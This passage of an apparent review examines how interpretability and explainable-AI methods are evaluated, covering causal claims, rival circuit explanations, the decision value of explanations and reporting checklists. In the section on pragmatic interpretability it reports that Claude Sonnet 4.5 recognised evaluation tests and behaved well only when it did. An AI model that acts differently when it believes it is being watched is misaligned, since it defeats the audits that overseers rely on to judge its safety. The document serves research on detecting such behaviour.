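The lowest rung is association. A researcher records a model's activations at one layer on many prompts and finds that they predict whether it refuses. She can conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer helps produce it, because something else encoded in an earlier layer might affect both the activations and the refusal.

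The middle rung is intervention. She replaces the activations at that layer and finds that the model refuses more or less often. She can now say that intervening there changes how often the model refuses under the conditions she tested. She has not shown that this is the only mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals).

The top rung of Pearl's ladder of causation concerns a single event. For example, the model complied with one jailbreak, and a researcher asks what change to its activations would have made it refuse. To answer with Pearl's three-step procedure, she infers from the record of that run what other factors determined the outcome, makes the change, and recomputes the output with those factors held fixed. The answer applies to that run and may not hold for any other prompt.

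Joshi and colleagues think that standard interventions rarely reach the top rung, counterfactuals, because they come without a model of what to hold fixed. This seems too strict for questions about activations, because an engineer can rerun the same prompt with the same random numbers and change only the activations. The objection is stronger for questions about concepts. To find out whether the model would have refused if it had classified the request as dangerous, the engineer must already know which activations encode that classification.

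Joshi and colleagues use the ladder to compare what researchers often claim with what their methods show:

| Method | Common claim | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The model represents this concept and computes with it | A classifier can decode the concept from the activations |
| SAE | The features are the model's own, unique set of concepts | The features are one sparse way of reconstructing the activations |
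| Written label for an SAE feature | The feature stands for the concept in the label | The label predicts which texts activate the feature |
| Circuit | This is the mechanism for the behaviour | Disabling the circuit changes the behaviour on the tested prompts |

The word "the" in the last claim implies that only one explanation fits the evidence. Establishing this is a problem of identifiability more than of rungs on the causal ladder, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. The standard test of {A} was already an intervention, and it still did not single out one explanation.

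To estimate how common such overstatement is, Joshi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 compare the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. It judged that 53.5% of the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence. The figure falls to 47% if phrases like "the circuit" are read only as names for what the researchers found. Seven language models classified the same claims and agreed only moderately (0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The study measures wording, and Joshi and colleagues say it should not count as evidence that the findings themselves are unreliable.

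### How many rivals are there?

In a very small network, researchers can count the competing explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute whether exactly one of two switches is up. They checked every possible circuit in the network and found 85 that each computed this perfectly on their own. On average, there were about 536 consistent ways to assign a logical operation, such as AND or OR, to each unit in a circuit, or more than 45,000 across all the circuits.

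Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. Different algorithms can compute the same rule. For instance, to tell whether exactly one of two switches is up, an algorithm could check that at least one is up and that they are not both up, or it could look for either of the two patterns in which only one is up. They tried two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, 159 in all. A match is perfect if changing a step of the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the corresponding units in the network.

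Larger networks had more rival explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. The circuit figures are underestimates because the researchers left out the densest circuits. Training a network on several rules at once reduced the number of explanations, though the effect levelled off after about four rules. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

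Méloux and colleagues concede that these networks differ drastically from language models. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, therefore looked for competing explanations in GPT-2, on the task of completing "John gave an apple to" with "Mary". They searched for a set of connections that could do the task with all other connections set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same ones. The two sets contain 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both always score the right name higher than the wrong one. They share only 96 connections, compared with about 46 for two random sets of the same sizes. After 20 searches, 7,382 connections had appeared in at least one set, but only 11 had appeared in every set.

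The result depends partly on D, the measure of error. Here a set of connections succeeded if it gave "Mary" a higher probability than "John". Using another search method, Chen and colleagues compared this kind of goal with a stricter one, matching GPT-2's probabilities for its whole vocabulary. The smallest overlap between any two circuits was 6% under the easier goal and 34% under the stricter one. They suspect that circuits found under the stricter goal include connections that have little to do with the task. Still, a researcher who wants to explain everything GPT-2 does with these sentences faces fewer rival explanations.

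The two sets are also less independent than A and B. When Chen and colleagues removed either one from GPT-2, the rest of the model did no better than guessing, although most of the other set was still in place. One reason may be that the sets share a small core of three connections. With everything else set to zero, these three get 86.7% of cases right. Removing any one of them from the full model leaves its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduces it to about 31%. Removing all three from the sets already found reduced the average accuracy of those sets to about 52%. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three from a new search, they found no set that got more than 80% right on the full task, though they did find good ones after splitting the task by the order of the names. The model may therefore need at least part of this core, at least when sentences with different name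 orders are mixed.

### An algorithm in a random network

Starting with an algorithm also requires a choice about E. The researcher needs an alignment map, which translates between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations. To test the map, she runs the network on two sentences, copies the activations that supposedly hold one variable from the first run into the second, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm implies. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give the right result. Most researchers allow only linear maps, which in practice amount to rotating the activations, but the theory does not require maps to be linear.

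Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the exercise is trivial without such a restriction, because a map with perfect accuracy then exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm that solves the same task. The main assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input, every layer can still lead to any output, and the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

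The experiments also applied flexible maps, which were themselves neural networks, to networks that could not do the task. With these maps, small networks with random weights scored over 80% on a task about whether pairs of inputs match, and language models with random weights scored 100% on choosing between two names. Since those models had learned nothing, the high scores must have come from the map. Comparison with a null model, as in the test for dead salmons, would reveal the problem.

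The theorem establishes that a perfect map exists, but not that researchers can find it or that it will work on new data. One of the three algorithms that Sutter and colleagues tried on the small networks stayed at about 50% even with a flexible map. On the names task, the maps failed when the test sentences contained names that were not in the training sentences, so they had partly memorised the names. Testing on new names is an easy way to catch such memorisation.

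Linear maps did better, in that their accuracy roughly followed how well the language model had learned the task. But allowing only linear maps assumes that the network encodes information linearly, and researchers have found that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that the linear results are more trustworthy, but say they cannot justify it formally.

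### Is there one true mechanism?

A realist about mechanisms holds that a network implements a particular algorithm, whether or not anyone can find it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend such a view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). They argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, so there is a fact about how well an explanation fits the model. A realist would see a long list of rival circuits as a sign that the tests are weak. The two-pathway network supports this view, because {A, B} was the right answer all along.

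Realists can add that different circuits may describe the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models that had to copy a sequence of words or word fragments, varying only how common these were in the training data. The circuits for rare words and fragments were larger and contained different connections, but connections specific to one frequency range also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections common to most ranges were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference in mechanism, the researchers trained small models that followed two rules using different components, and the tests detected the difference.

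Other results suggest that one task can involve several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for variants of the same task, such as active and passive sentences. Each circuit also worked on the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of large components are consistent within a task, but disabling one of these circuits damages other tasks as much as its own. Disabling a circuit made of individual neurons damages its own task most, but circuits of this kind for the same task have few neurons in common.

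This counts against the common assumption that each task researchers have named corresponds to one small, stable part of the network. It doesn't refute realism about the network, whose weights and activations are plain facts. A realist who wants to find the true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out, so, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, realists have more reason than anyone to care about identifiability.

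### Choosing by simplicity

Scientists often face several theories that fit the data and choose the simplest, or the one that explains the most. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call such qualities explanatory virtues if they are reliable signs of truth. For choosing between explanations of a network, they consider three especially important:

- **Simplicity** has at least three measures, which can rank explanations differently. One counts the entities in the explanation, another the bits needed to write it down, and another the length of the shortest program that generates it. Counting entities treats a very complicated component and a trivial one alike.
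- **Being hard to vary** means that no small edit would improve the balance of fit and complexity. They express this balance as log P(data | explanation) − complexity, and a hard-to-vary explanation is a local maximum of it.
- **Fruitfulness** is success with observations that nobody had when they devised the explanation.

The first two criteria, simplicity and being hard to vary, give the wrong answer in the two-pathway network if the data cover only its ordinary behaviour. {A} is simple and hard to vary, because deleting A ruins the fit and adding B only makes the explanation longer. The same is true of {B}. The correct explanation, {A, B}, counts as easy to improve, because deleting either component shortens it without worsening the fit. Fruitfulness favours {A, B} only once the new observations include interventions on A and B, and those interventions are enough to identify it without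 appealing to simplicity.

Simplicity is more useful against the flexible alignment maps, which are suspect because they are so complex. But applying it requires a way to weigh complexity against accuracy, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to do this. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity could not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation. In the framework's terms, the virtues narrow E or make some of its members more probable at the start. A researcher who relies on them adds an assumption and should state it.

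### Is one useful explanation enough?

A pragmatist may accept several explanations that fit the evidence equally well, and a unique explanation may be out of reach anyway. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which start from different basic quantities but yield the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues cite these as two theories that experiments cannot decide between, and suggest that explanations of networks may face a similar limit. They also describe a dispute over a method for finding the activations that encode a variable. Critics said that its interventions could activate normally dormant pathways, so its explanations might misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders replied in part that the explanations still allowed researchers to predict and control the model.

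Joshi and colleagues object that an explanation's success on one task is informative about another only if it rules out explanations that would work on the first and fail on the second. Such failures occur. Researchers have edited a fact stored in a model, then found that the model still gave the old answer when the question was rephrased. Probes built on SAE features have failed on data that differed from their training data. A pragmatist can accept this and add rephrased questions and new kinds of data to μ, which leaves a disagreement about which questions to include. If two explanations agree on every question anyone will ask, choosing either does no harm, but a safety engineer can rarely be sure what those questions will be.

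How much ambiguity is acceptable also depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that sorting prompts into two groups requires very little identification of features, because a classifier works just as well if those features are linear mixtures of one another. Steering a model towards honesty requires separating the group of features connected with honesty from the rest. Editing one piece of stored knowledge requires identifying individual features.

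The bank can use either {A} or {B} to flag letters that mention a job loss, because each component is on exactly when a letter mentions one. But an engineer who wants to stop job losses from affecting the recommendation has to know about both.

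## Does an explanation improve decisions?

Suppose the bank's flag for job losses is accurate, and a loan officer sees it next to the model's recommendation. She may make better decisions, or she may only agree with the model more often. Tests of whether an explanation matches the model cannot show which happens, because they do not involve the officer.

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations of explanations into three levels, according to who takes part and how realistic the task is:

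- **Application-grounded.** Experts do the real task, or part of it. Loan officers would decide on applications with and without the flag. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want to know how much an explanation written by a person would have helped.
- **Human-grounded.** Lay people do a simplified task, such as choosing the better of two explanations or predicting the model's output from an input and an explanation. This is cheaper, and it suits general questions such as how much people can absorb in a hurry.
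- **Functionally grounded.** Nobody takes part. Researchers score the explanation on a formal stand-in for quality, such as how few features it mentions. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this mainly when experiments with people have already validated the stand-in, when the method is immature, or when such experiments would be unethical.

The cheaper levels are useful to the extent that they predict results on real tasks. To find out when they do, Doshi-Velez and Kim propose a large table with a row for each real task, a column for each method, and the method's measured benefit in each cell. Filling the table would be expensive because every cell requires an experiment. There is already some evidence that results can differ between levels. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which people's ability to guess a model's output was a misleading indicator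 of how well they made decisions with its help.

### What could an explanation be worth?

Even an experiment on the real task can be hard to interpret. If loan officers do no better with an explanation, the explanation may be poor, or the task may have left it nothing to improve. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, separate these cases with decision theory, the mathematics of choice under uncertainty. In their main example, a physician decides whether to order a biopsy, and they describe the task in four parts:

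- The **state** is the fact she doesn't know, here whether the patient has the disease.
- The **action** is what she chooses, a biopsy or no biopsy.
- The **utility** is a score for each action in each state. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Declining a biopsy scores 0.5 either way.
- The **signal** is everything she sees before choosing, such as a scan, a model's risk score and an explanation of that score.

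The researcher also needs data on how often each signal occurs with each state. The flat score of 0.5 is a simplification, because missing a disease is worse than sparing a healthy patient.

Suppose 30% of patients have the disease (the risks in this example are invented). The expected utility of a biopsy equals the patient's risk, so the physician should order one only if the risk is above 0.5. If she knows nothing about individual patients, her best policy is to decline every biopsy, which scores 0.5. If she knew exactly who was ill, she would score

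0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65

No information can therefore be worth more than 0.15 in this task. Now suppose that she sees only an explanation, which sorts patients into a group of 40% with a risk of 0.6 and a group of 60% with a risk of 0.1. She orders biopsies for the first group and declines them for the second:

0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.54

The explanation is worth 0.04, about a quarter of the maximum.

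Information has value here only if it changes what she does. If an explanation sorted the patients into 40% at a risk of 0.45 and 60% at a risk of 0.2, she would know more about their risks but would still decline every biopsy and gain nothing. The first explanation would also be useless if the payoff for declining were 0.7, because neither group's risk would be high enough to justify a biopsy. Experts may disagree about payoffs. Physicians, for example, may weigh a missed diagnosis differently in a younger patient and an older one. In such cases, Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation for many payoffs and reporting the lowest value.

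### Why an ideal reader gains nothing

In this example the physician saw only the explanation. In practice she would also have the scan, which changes the result. Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal reasoner who already has the model's inputs and prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from them. An ideal reasoner knows how often each signal occurs with each state and always chooses the best action.

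The proof is short. Anyone who has the inputs x and the prediction ŷ could compute the explanation z for themselves, so seeing it leaves the probability of disease unchanged:

P(disease | x, ŷ, z) = P(disease | x, ŷ)

The same probability leads to the same action and the same expected utility. Economists call z a "garbling" of x and ŷ, a processed version that can lose information about the state but cannot add any. LIME's random sampling doesn't change this, because the random numbers are unrelated to the patient's health. By the same argument, even the model's prediction doesn't improve the decisions of an ideal reasoner who has all of the model's inputs.

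Real physicians can benefit from a good prediction, so they are not ideal reasoners. Guo and colleagues conclude that anyone who offers such an explanation assumes that its recipients are irrational to some degree. Hullman's blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* describes the benefit as "unlocking" information that was already in front of the reader. For instance, a physician might miss a faint shadow on a scan until a heatmap draws her attention to it.

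It is harsh to call some of these readers irrational. Unlike the ideal reasoner, a physician who has seen a few thousand scans does not know in advance what every possible scan implies, however well she reasons. The model may have learned from far more scans, and an explanation could pass some of that knowledge on to her. The theorem also does not cover readers who lack the inputs. A loan officer who sees only Alex's score could learn from the bar chart that his payment rate counted against him.

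### Three values of an explanation

Because of this theorem, Guo and colleagues define three values instead of measuring an explanation's potential only by what it reveals on its own.

The theoretical value is how much higher an ideal reasoner scores with the inputs than with no information about the individual case. In the biopsy example, it is 0.15 if the scans show with certainty who is ill. It is the same for every explanation method, because it measures how much the score on the task can improve when decisions take individual cases into account. If it is close to zero and people already make the best choice for the average case, no explanation can help much.

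The human-complementary value is the part of this potential that people's own decisions leave unused. Suppose physicians working without the explanation order biopsies for 20% of patients, and 80% of those patients have the disease. The physicians score 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.56, which leaves 0.09 to gain. Suppose also that all the patients they select for biopsy are in the explanation's high-risk group. The rest of that group then has a risk of only 0.4, too low for a biopsy. An ideal reasoner who saw both the physicians' decisions and the explanation would therefore still score 0.56. By itself, the explanation adds nothing to these physicians' decisions, although it would improve the score of someone with no other information by 0.04.

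The explanation could still help physicians notice something in the scan, but only an experiment can show whether it does. An explanation's behavioural value is the change in people's average score when they receive it. If physicians who saw this explanation scored 0.58, its behavioural value would be 0.02, out of a possible 0.09. The value can be negative if the explanation misleads people.

Guo and colleagues recommend checking the first two values before testing an explanation on anyone. They tried this on hospital records and chest X-rays, and estimated a theoretical value of about 0.12, a quarter of the baseline score. LIME, SHAP and two kinds of example-based explanation revealed much less than that by themselves, though the examples revealed more than the attributions. The estimates are rough because no two scans are identical, and the researchers had to group similar ones to keep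 the ideal reasoner from memorising the answer for each scan. The "human decisions" also came from a program that applied rules to radiologists' reports, not from physicians choosing whether to order a biopsy.

### Two experiments with opposite results

Guo and colleagues also reanalysed two experiments with real participants. In one, from Lai and Tan's *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), crowdworkers tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fakes. Without help, they were right 51.1% of the time, about the same as guessing, while a simple model was right 87% of the time. Seeing the model's answer raised participants' accuracy to 61.9%. Adding a heatmap of the ten words with the largest weights in the model raised it to 72.5%.

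The other experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, used reviews of beers and books, and participants had to decide whether each was positive or negative. The table shows Guo and colleagues' estimates of how much each explanation changed accuracy:

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Heatmap | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
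| Fake hotel reviews | Heatmap of random words | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Book reviews | Four kinds of highlighting | 0.00 to 0.01 | All include zero |
| Beer reviews | Four kinds of highlighting | −0.02 to 0.00 | One lies entirely below zero |

The random heatmaps highlighted as many words as the real ones but contained no information about the model's reasons. They still produced about two-thirds of the real heatmaps' benefit. Both kinds made participants follow the model more often, which helps people who can otherwise only guess, because the model is right 87% of the time. With the real heatmaps, participants gave the model's answer on 78.7% of reviews. If they had chosen those reviews at random, they would have been right 71.2% of the time (0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13). They were actually right 72.5% of the time, so hardly any of their accuracy came from noticing when the model was wrong.

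Other details had a similar effect, even false ones. When Lai and Tan stated that the model was correct only 50% of the time, participants followed it more than when they saw no figure. This effect disappeared when the researchers added that the model was correct "5 out of 10 times".

Bansal and colleagues had noticed that explanations seemed to help mainly in experiments like this one, where the AI was much more accurate than people and would have done better alone than the two did together. So for each product they chose 50 reviews that the model classified correctly 84% of the time, about as often as people did. Participants who saw the model's answer and stated confidence judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly, compared with 82% for people working alone and 84% for the model. Highlighting words to explain the model's answer did not improve accuracy further.

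On the beer reviews, highlighting the evidence for the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The same happened with questions from a law school admission test, where the explanations were sentences adapted from an expert's answer book. Participants' opinions were a poor guide to whether the explanations made them more accurate. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw highlights chosen by a person found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but the first group was not significantly more accurate.

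Guo and colleagues' framework suggests why the two experiments differ. Participants' own judgements about fake reviews contained little information, so there was a lot to gain. In the sentiment tasks, most of the explanations added almost nothing to what people's decisions already contained. Guo and colleagues say that their method would have predicted the disappointing result in the sentiment tasks. That is plausible, but they made the calculation years after the results came out, and two experiments are a small sample.

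### Results from hundreds of experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two, people or AI, was better alone. Whether the AI explained its output made no significant difference to either result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may wish to pay less attention to explanations.

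The results are evidence against the idea that adding an explanation reliably improves decisions, but weaker evidence that explanations don't work. The analysis compares experiments with and without explanations, and those experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. It also pools explanations of every kind. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that an explanation's effect depends on the type of AI, but they had too few studies to check. Guo and colleagues' framework gives another reason for caution, because an average can include many tasks on which no explanation could have helped.

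In October 2026 the same team published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a much larger analysis of experiments with generative AI, covering 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. AI agents find and read the papers. The overall pattern was the same. People with AI did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.53. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. This time, however, gains over people alone were larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

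Exploratory evidence suggests that explanations written by recent language models may be more useful than highlighted words. The researchers tested many characteristics of the experiments without correcting for the number of comparisons, and they warn that such associations do not establish causes. They report this association only for gains over people working alone. Persuasion could also produce those gains, because the AI was better than people at decision tasks and following it more often would tend to raise their scores.

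### Practical tests for research on language models

Researchers who study the internals of language models have begun to demand practical results from their own tools. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) recommends grounding each project in a proxy task, an objective test on which success would be evidence of progress towards a larger goal. The team's larger goal is to make very capable AI safe.

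Their main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by its developer, Anthropic. The model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0% because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. When researchers found and subtracted a pattern in its activations associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. This result changed what Anthropic could conclude from its audit, and the researchers did not need a full account of how the model recognises tests to obtain it. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, adds that this simple technique worked better here than more complex ones.

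The team's experience with SAEs was one reason for the change. It had spent much of 2024 trying to improve them, and judged its progress by how accurately an SAE could reconstruct a network's activations from a given number of active features. This is an evaluation at Doshi-Velez and Kim's third level, and nobody had validated this measure as a proxy for usefulness. Although the team could reduce the reconstruction error, it could not say how low the error had to be for an SAE to be useful.

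Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had predicted that a classifier built on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features would cope better with unfamiliar data. In 2025, they reported that SAEs did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in such data, and that the team was giving basic SAE research a lower priority. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found that SAEs looked promising for tasks such as spotting poor-quality data, until simple methods achieved similar results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers warn that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

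These results concern tasks where the researcher knows what to look for, which favors probes. Nanda and colleagues still consider SAEs useful for discovering things nobody expected. They also recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as asking the model or reading its chain of thought, and designing new ones only when those fail. A new method then has to improve on the best simple alternative, rather than only on having no help.

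Guo and colleagues tested SAE explanations with their framework. They trained two networks on online comments, one with toxic comments included and one without. The task was to tell which kind of network had processed a comment, given the comment and the network's most important SAE features. The top three features contained nearly all the useful information. Showing one or two features did not improve accuracy, while showing three improved it by 0.02 and showing five by 0.04, well short of the potential improvement.

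However, the decisions were made by Qwen3-14B, an open-weight language model, rather than by people. The "behavioural" value in this audit therefore measures how well Qwen used the features, and a trained human auditor might do much better. (Claude also gained nothing from an SAE when predicting the effects of prompt edits, in the experiment by Karvonen and colleagues.) The theorem about ideal reasoners does not apply to this task, because it assumes a single fixed model. Here the unknown is which model produced the features, so the features can reveal something that the comment cannot.

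### Can a wrong explanation be useful?

The random heatmaps improved decisions without containing any information about the model's reasons, so a gain in accuracy does not show that an explanation is correct. A correct explanation can also fail to improve decisions if it contains only what its readers already knew. Guo and colleagues likewise regard faithfulness as neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to help people.

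Even for someone who cares only about decisions, one problem with a random heatmap is that its benefit depends on the model remaining good. Suppose the writers of fake reviews changed their style and the model's accuracy fell to 40%. People who still followed it on 78.7% of reviews, whether or not it was right, would be correct about 44% of the time, which is worse than guessing. An explanation would protect them only if it helped them notice the model's mistakes.

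An experiment can check whether an explanation informed people or only persuaded them. Bansal and colleagues reported accuracy separately for cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong. Lai and Tan included random heatmaps as a comparison, which serve the same purpose as a null model. A study without either precaution cannot separate the two effects. Some purposes also require a correct explanation, whatever its effect on average accuracy. To contest his refusal, Alex needs an explanation that is true of his case, and checking that still requires tests of faithfulness, despite their limits.

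### Who should take part in the study?

Biecek and Samek call it a fallacy that user studies are the ultimate validation of an explanation method. They argue that such studies are unnecessary for tools that only developers will see, and can give a false result if they recruit the wrong people. For example, a tool for expert radiologists who know the technology may look useless when tested on inexperienced medical students.

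Their own standard is that a method is good if it provides a measurable benefit, which may differ for the lay user, the radiologist and the developer. This is very close to Guo and colleagues' position, so the dispute is mostly about which people and which task. For debugging, Guo and colleagues define the action as the repaired model and the utility as its accuracy on new data. Such a study needs engineers, but researchers do not have to ask anyone's opinion of the explanation.

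Some methods are still too new for anyone to use. Doshi-Velez and Kim allow these to be evaluated without human participants, and recruiting radiologists to test a method that fails on artificial data would be wasteful. The SAE research shows the risk of relying on such evaluations for long.

### Is understanding worth having for its own sake?

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse science if they had considered only plans likely to prove useful within ten years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a related criticism of judging research on network internals by a chosen measure of practical success. The case for that research was that real understanding would prove useful in ways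 nobody could specify in advance.

In the summary of their post, Nanda and colleagues recommend that researchers follow their curiosity for a limited time, then use a proxy task to check what they have found. This seems a reasonable way for one team to avoid fooling itself, though a whole field that did the same might abandon slow ideas too early. That risk is a stronger argument for allowing exploration than for accepting untested claims. A researcher who says she now understands a network should be able to do something she couldn't do before, even if only to predict the network's behaviour.

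Guo and colleagues' framework can score beliefs as well as actions, but their version rewards a belief only for leading to the right action. The physician gets the same score whether she puts a patient's risk at 0.51 or 0.99, since she orders a biopsy in both cases. Other scoring rules measure how accurate the belief is. One common rule uses the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Under that rule, the explanation that sorted patients into risks of 0.45 and 0.2 would reduce her average error from 0.21 to 0.195, although it never changed a decision. Researchers can therefore measure understanding without tying it to a choice, as long as they specify what the reader should have understood.

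An explanation can also show that the utility was wrong. A reader of Hullman's post imagines an AI adviser that correctly predicts that a student will regret studying physics, and explains that this is because the department mistreats women. She might enrol anyway, out of indignation, and score worse on the adviser's measure of regret while acting on values that the measure leaves out. Another reader points out that radiologists who are responsible for their decisions may refuse to use a system they cannot review. An explanation that persuades them to use a good system could therefore be worthwhile even if it doesn't make the system more accurate. Hullman agrees that a full theory should cover cases where the researcher has described the decision wrongly, but doubts that most vague XAI papers are vague for that reason.

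Alex's right to an explanation does not depend on whether it makes the bank's lending more accurate. His own choice fits the framework well enough. The state is whether the refusal rests on a mistake, and the action is to contest or accept it. But someone has to choose the utility function, and the bank and Alex would probably choose different ones.

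## What should the authors of a method have to state?

Before anyone can test an explanation, someone has to choose several things, including a utility function, the explanation's audience, the question it answers and the result that would count as failure. Moshkovitz and colleagues measured how often researchers state such choices in their papers, and they propose a checklist to make this more common.

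### What do researchers report now?

The 617 papers they analysed come from six recent editions of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the leading machine learning conferences. They searched the abstracts for words such as "explainable" and "interpretable". Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, then removed papers that were mainly about something else and answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each of the rest. According to its answers:

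- 77% of the papers proposed a new method as their main contribution.
- 56% claimed to test whether explanations were faithful.
- 11% gave a formal definition of what explaining a model means.
- 11% reported a study with users.

Gemini recorded what researchers claimed, not whether their work was sound, so the 56% includes weak tests as well as good ones. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of its more than 12,000 answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88%). With a sample that small, the true rate of agreement could easily be anywhere from 70% to 96%, and it could differ between questions. If Gemini were wrong about user studies in 12% of the papers, the real share with a user study could be as low as 1% or as high as 23%. Errors of that size would not close the gap between 77% and 11%, so although the figures are rough, new methods almost certainly far outnumber definitions and user studies.

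Two other results are more encouraging. About half of the papers were mainly about models that are readable by design, which have less need for a separate test of faithfulness. And 76% claimed to demonstrate a practical benefit in an experiment, such as debugging a model or finding a spurious correlation. At most about one in seven of those can have included a user study, but that may not matter for debugging, since researchers can measure whether the repaired model is more accurate.

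The project grew out of a 2023 workshop that sought papers on practical applications. Srinivas (2026), one of the organisers, recalls in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* that surprisingly few researchers submitted any. One submission used XAI to improve solar cell manufacturing.

### What do users of the methods say?

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people who had used post-hoc methods. Most were academics, and six worked in industry. They more often chose a method because it was easy to implement (53%) or popular (47%) than because rigorous research supported it (29%).

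Fifteen of them (44.1%) said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation. Five had assumed their explanations were correct because they matched expectations. Still, 26 of the 34 (about three quarters) said the methods had helped them at least moderately. Since 15 and 26 add up to seven more than 34, at least seven found a method helpful without knowing how to check its explanations.

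The 34 people surveyed were not a random sample of everyone who uses these methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who like the tools may have been more willing to answer, and six people cannot represent industry. Even if the sample had been random, the share of users who cannot check the quality of explanations could plausibly lie anywhere between 29% and 61%, and the share who find the methods helpful between 60% and 88%. The survey does show that even experienced users can value explanations they have no way to check, but not how common this is or whether the methods really helped. The data scientists whom Kaur and colleagues tested were also confident in charts they misread.

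### Three procedures

The checklist of Moshkovitz and colleagues is for people who write or review papers. It has five criteria:

| Criterion | Meets it | Fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear definition | A precise goal, such as finding the smallest change that alters a prediction | Extracting "human-understandable concepts" without defining a concept |
| Falsifiable claims | An experiment could refute the main claim | Claims that rest on axioms, with no evidence |
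| Faithfulness | Tests that match the stated goal | A picture that looks right |
| Application | A concrete use in the real world | A vague claim that the method "helps trust" |
| Evaluation in context | A trial with the intended users in the real setting | Artificial metrics alone |

Srinivas adds that a paper can be good without meeting all five, and admits that the team's own papers do not always meet them all. He comes closest to requiring falsifiability, since he thinks researchers should consider removing any claim that is not easily falsifiable.

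Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness*, describe a process that begins before there is a method:

1. Find out what particular users need to know.
2. Turn that need into a formal problem, with requirements that a solution must meet.
3. Design a method to solve the problem.
4. Analyse mathematically whether the method meets the requirements.
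5. Test it on data with known correct explanations.
6. Improve it in other respects.

Much current research is on the last step, such as making explanations more robust or consistent. Haufe and colleagues consider this premature until a method provably solves a well-defined problem.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a workflow for reporting a finding. Researchers first declare which behaviour they are explaining, on which inputs, and how they will measure error. They report how much error remains in their best explanation, and whether other explanations fit equally well. They estimate uncertainty, for example by repeating the analysis with different datasets or random seeds, and compare the result with null models. Finally, they state the scope of the claim, such as whether it is descriptive or causal. The paper intends null models, uncertainty and scope as firm requirements,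 and the mathematical notation as optional. Much of this takes little compute, since several kinds of null model need no retraining and researchers can reuse activations already recorded.

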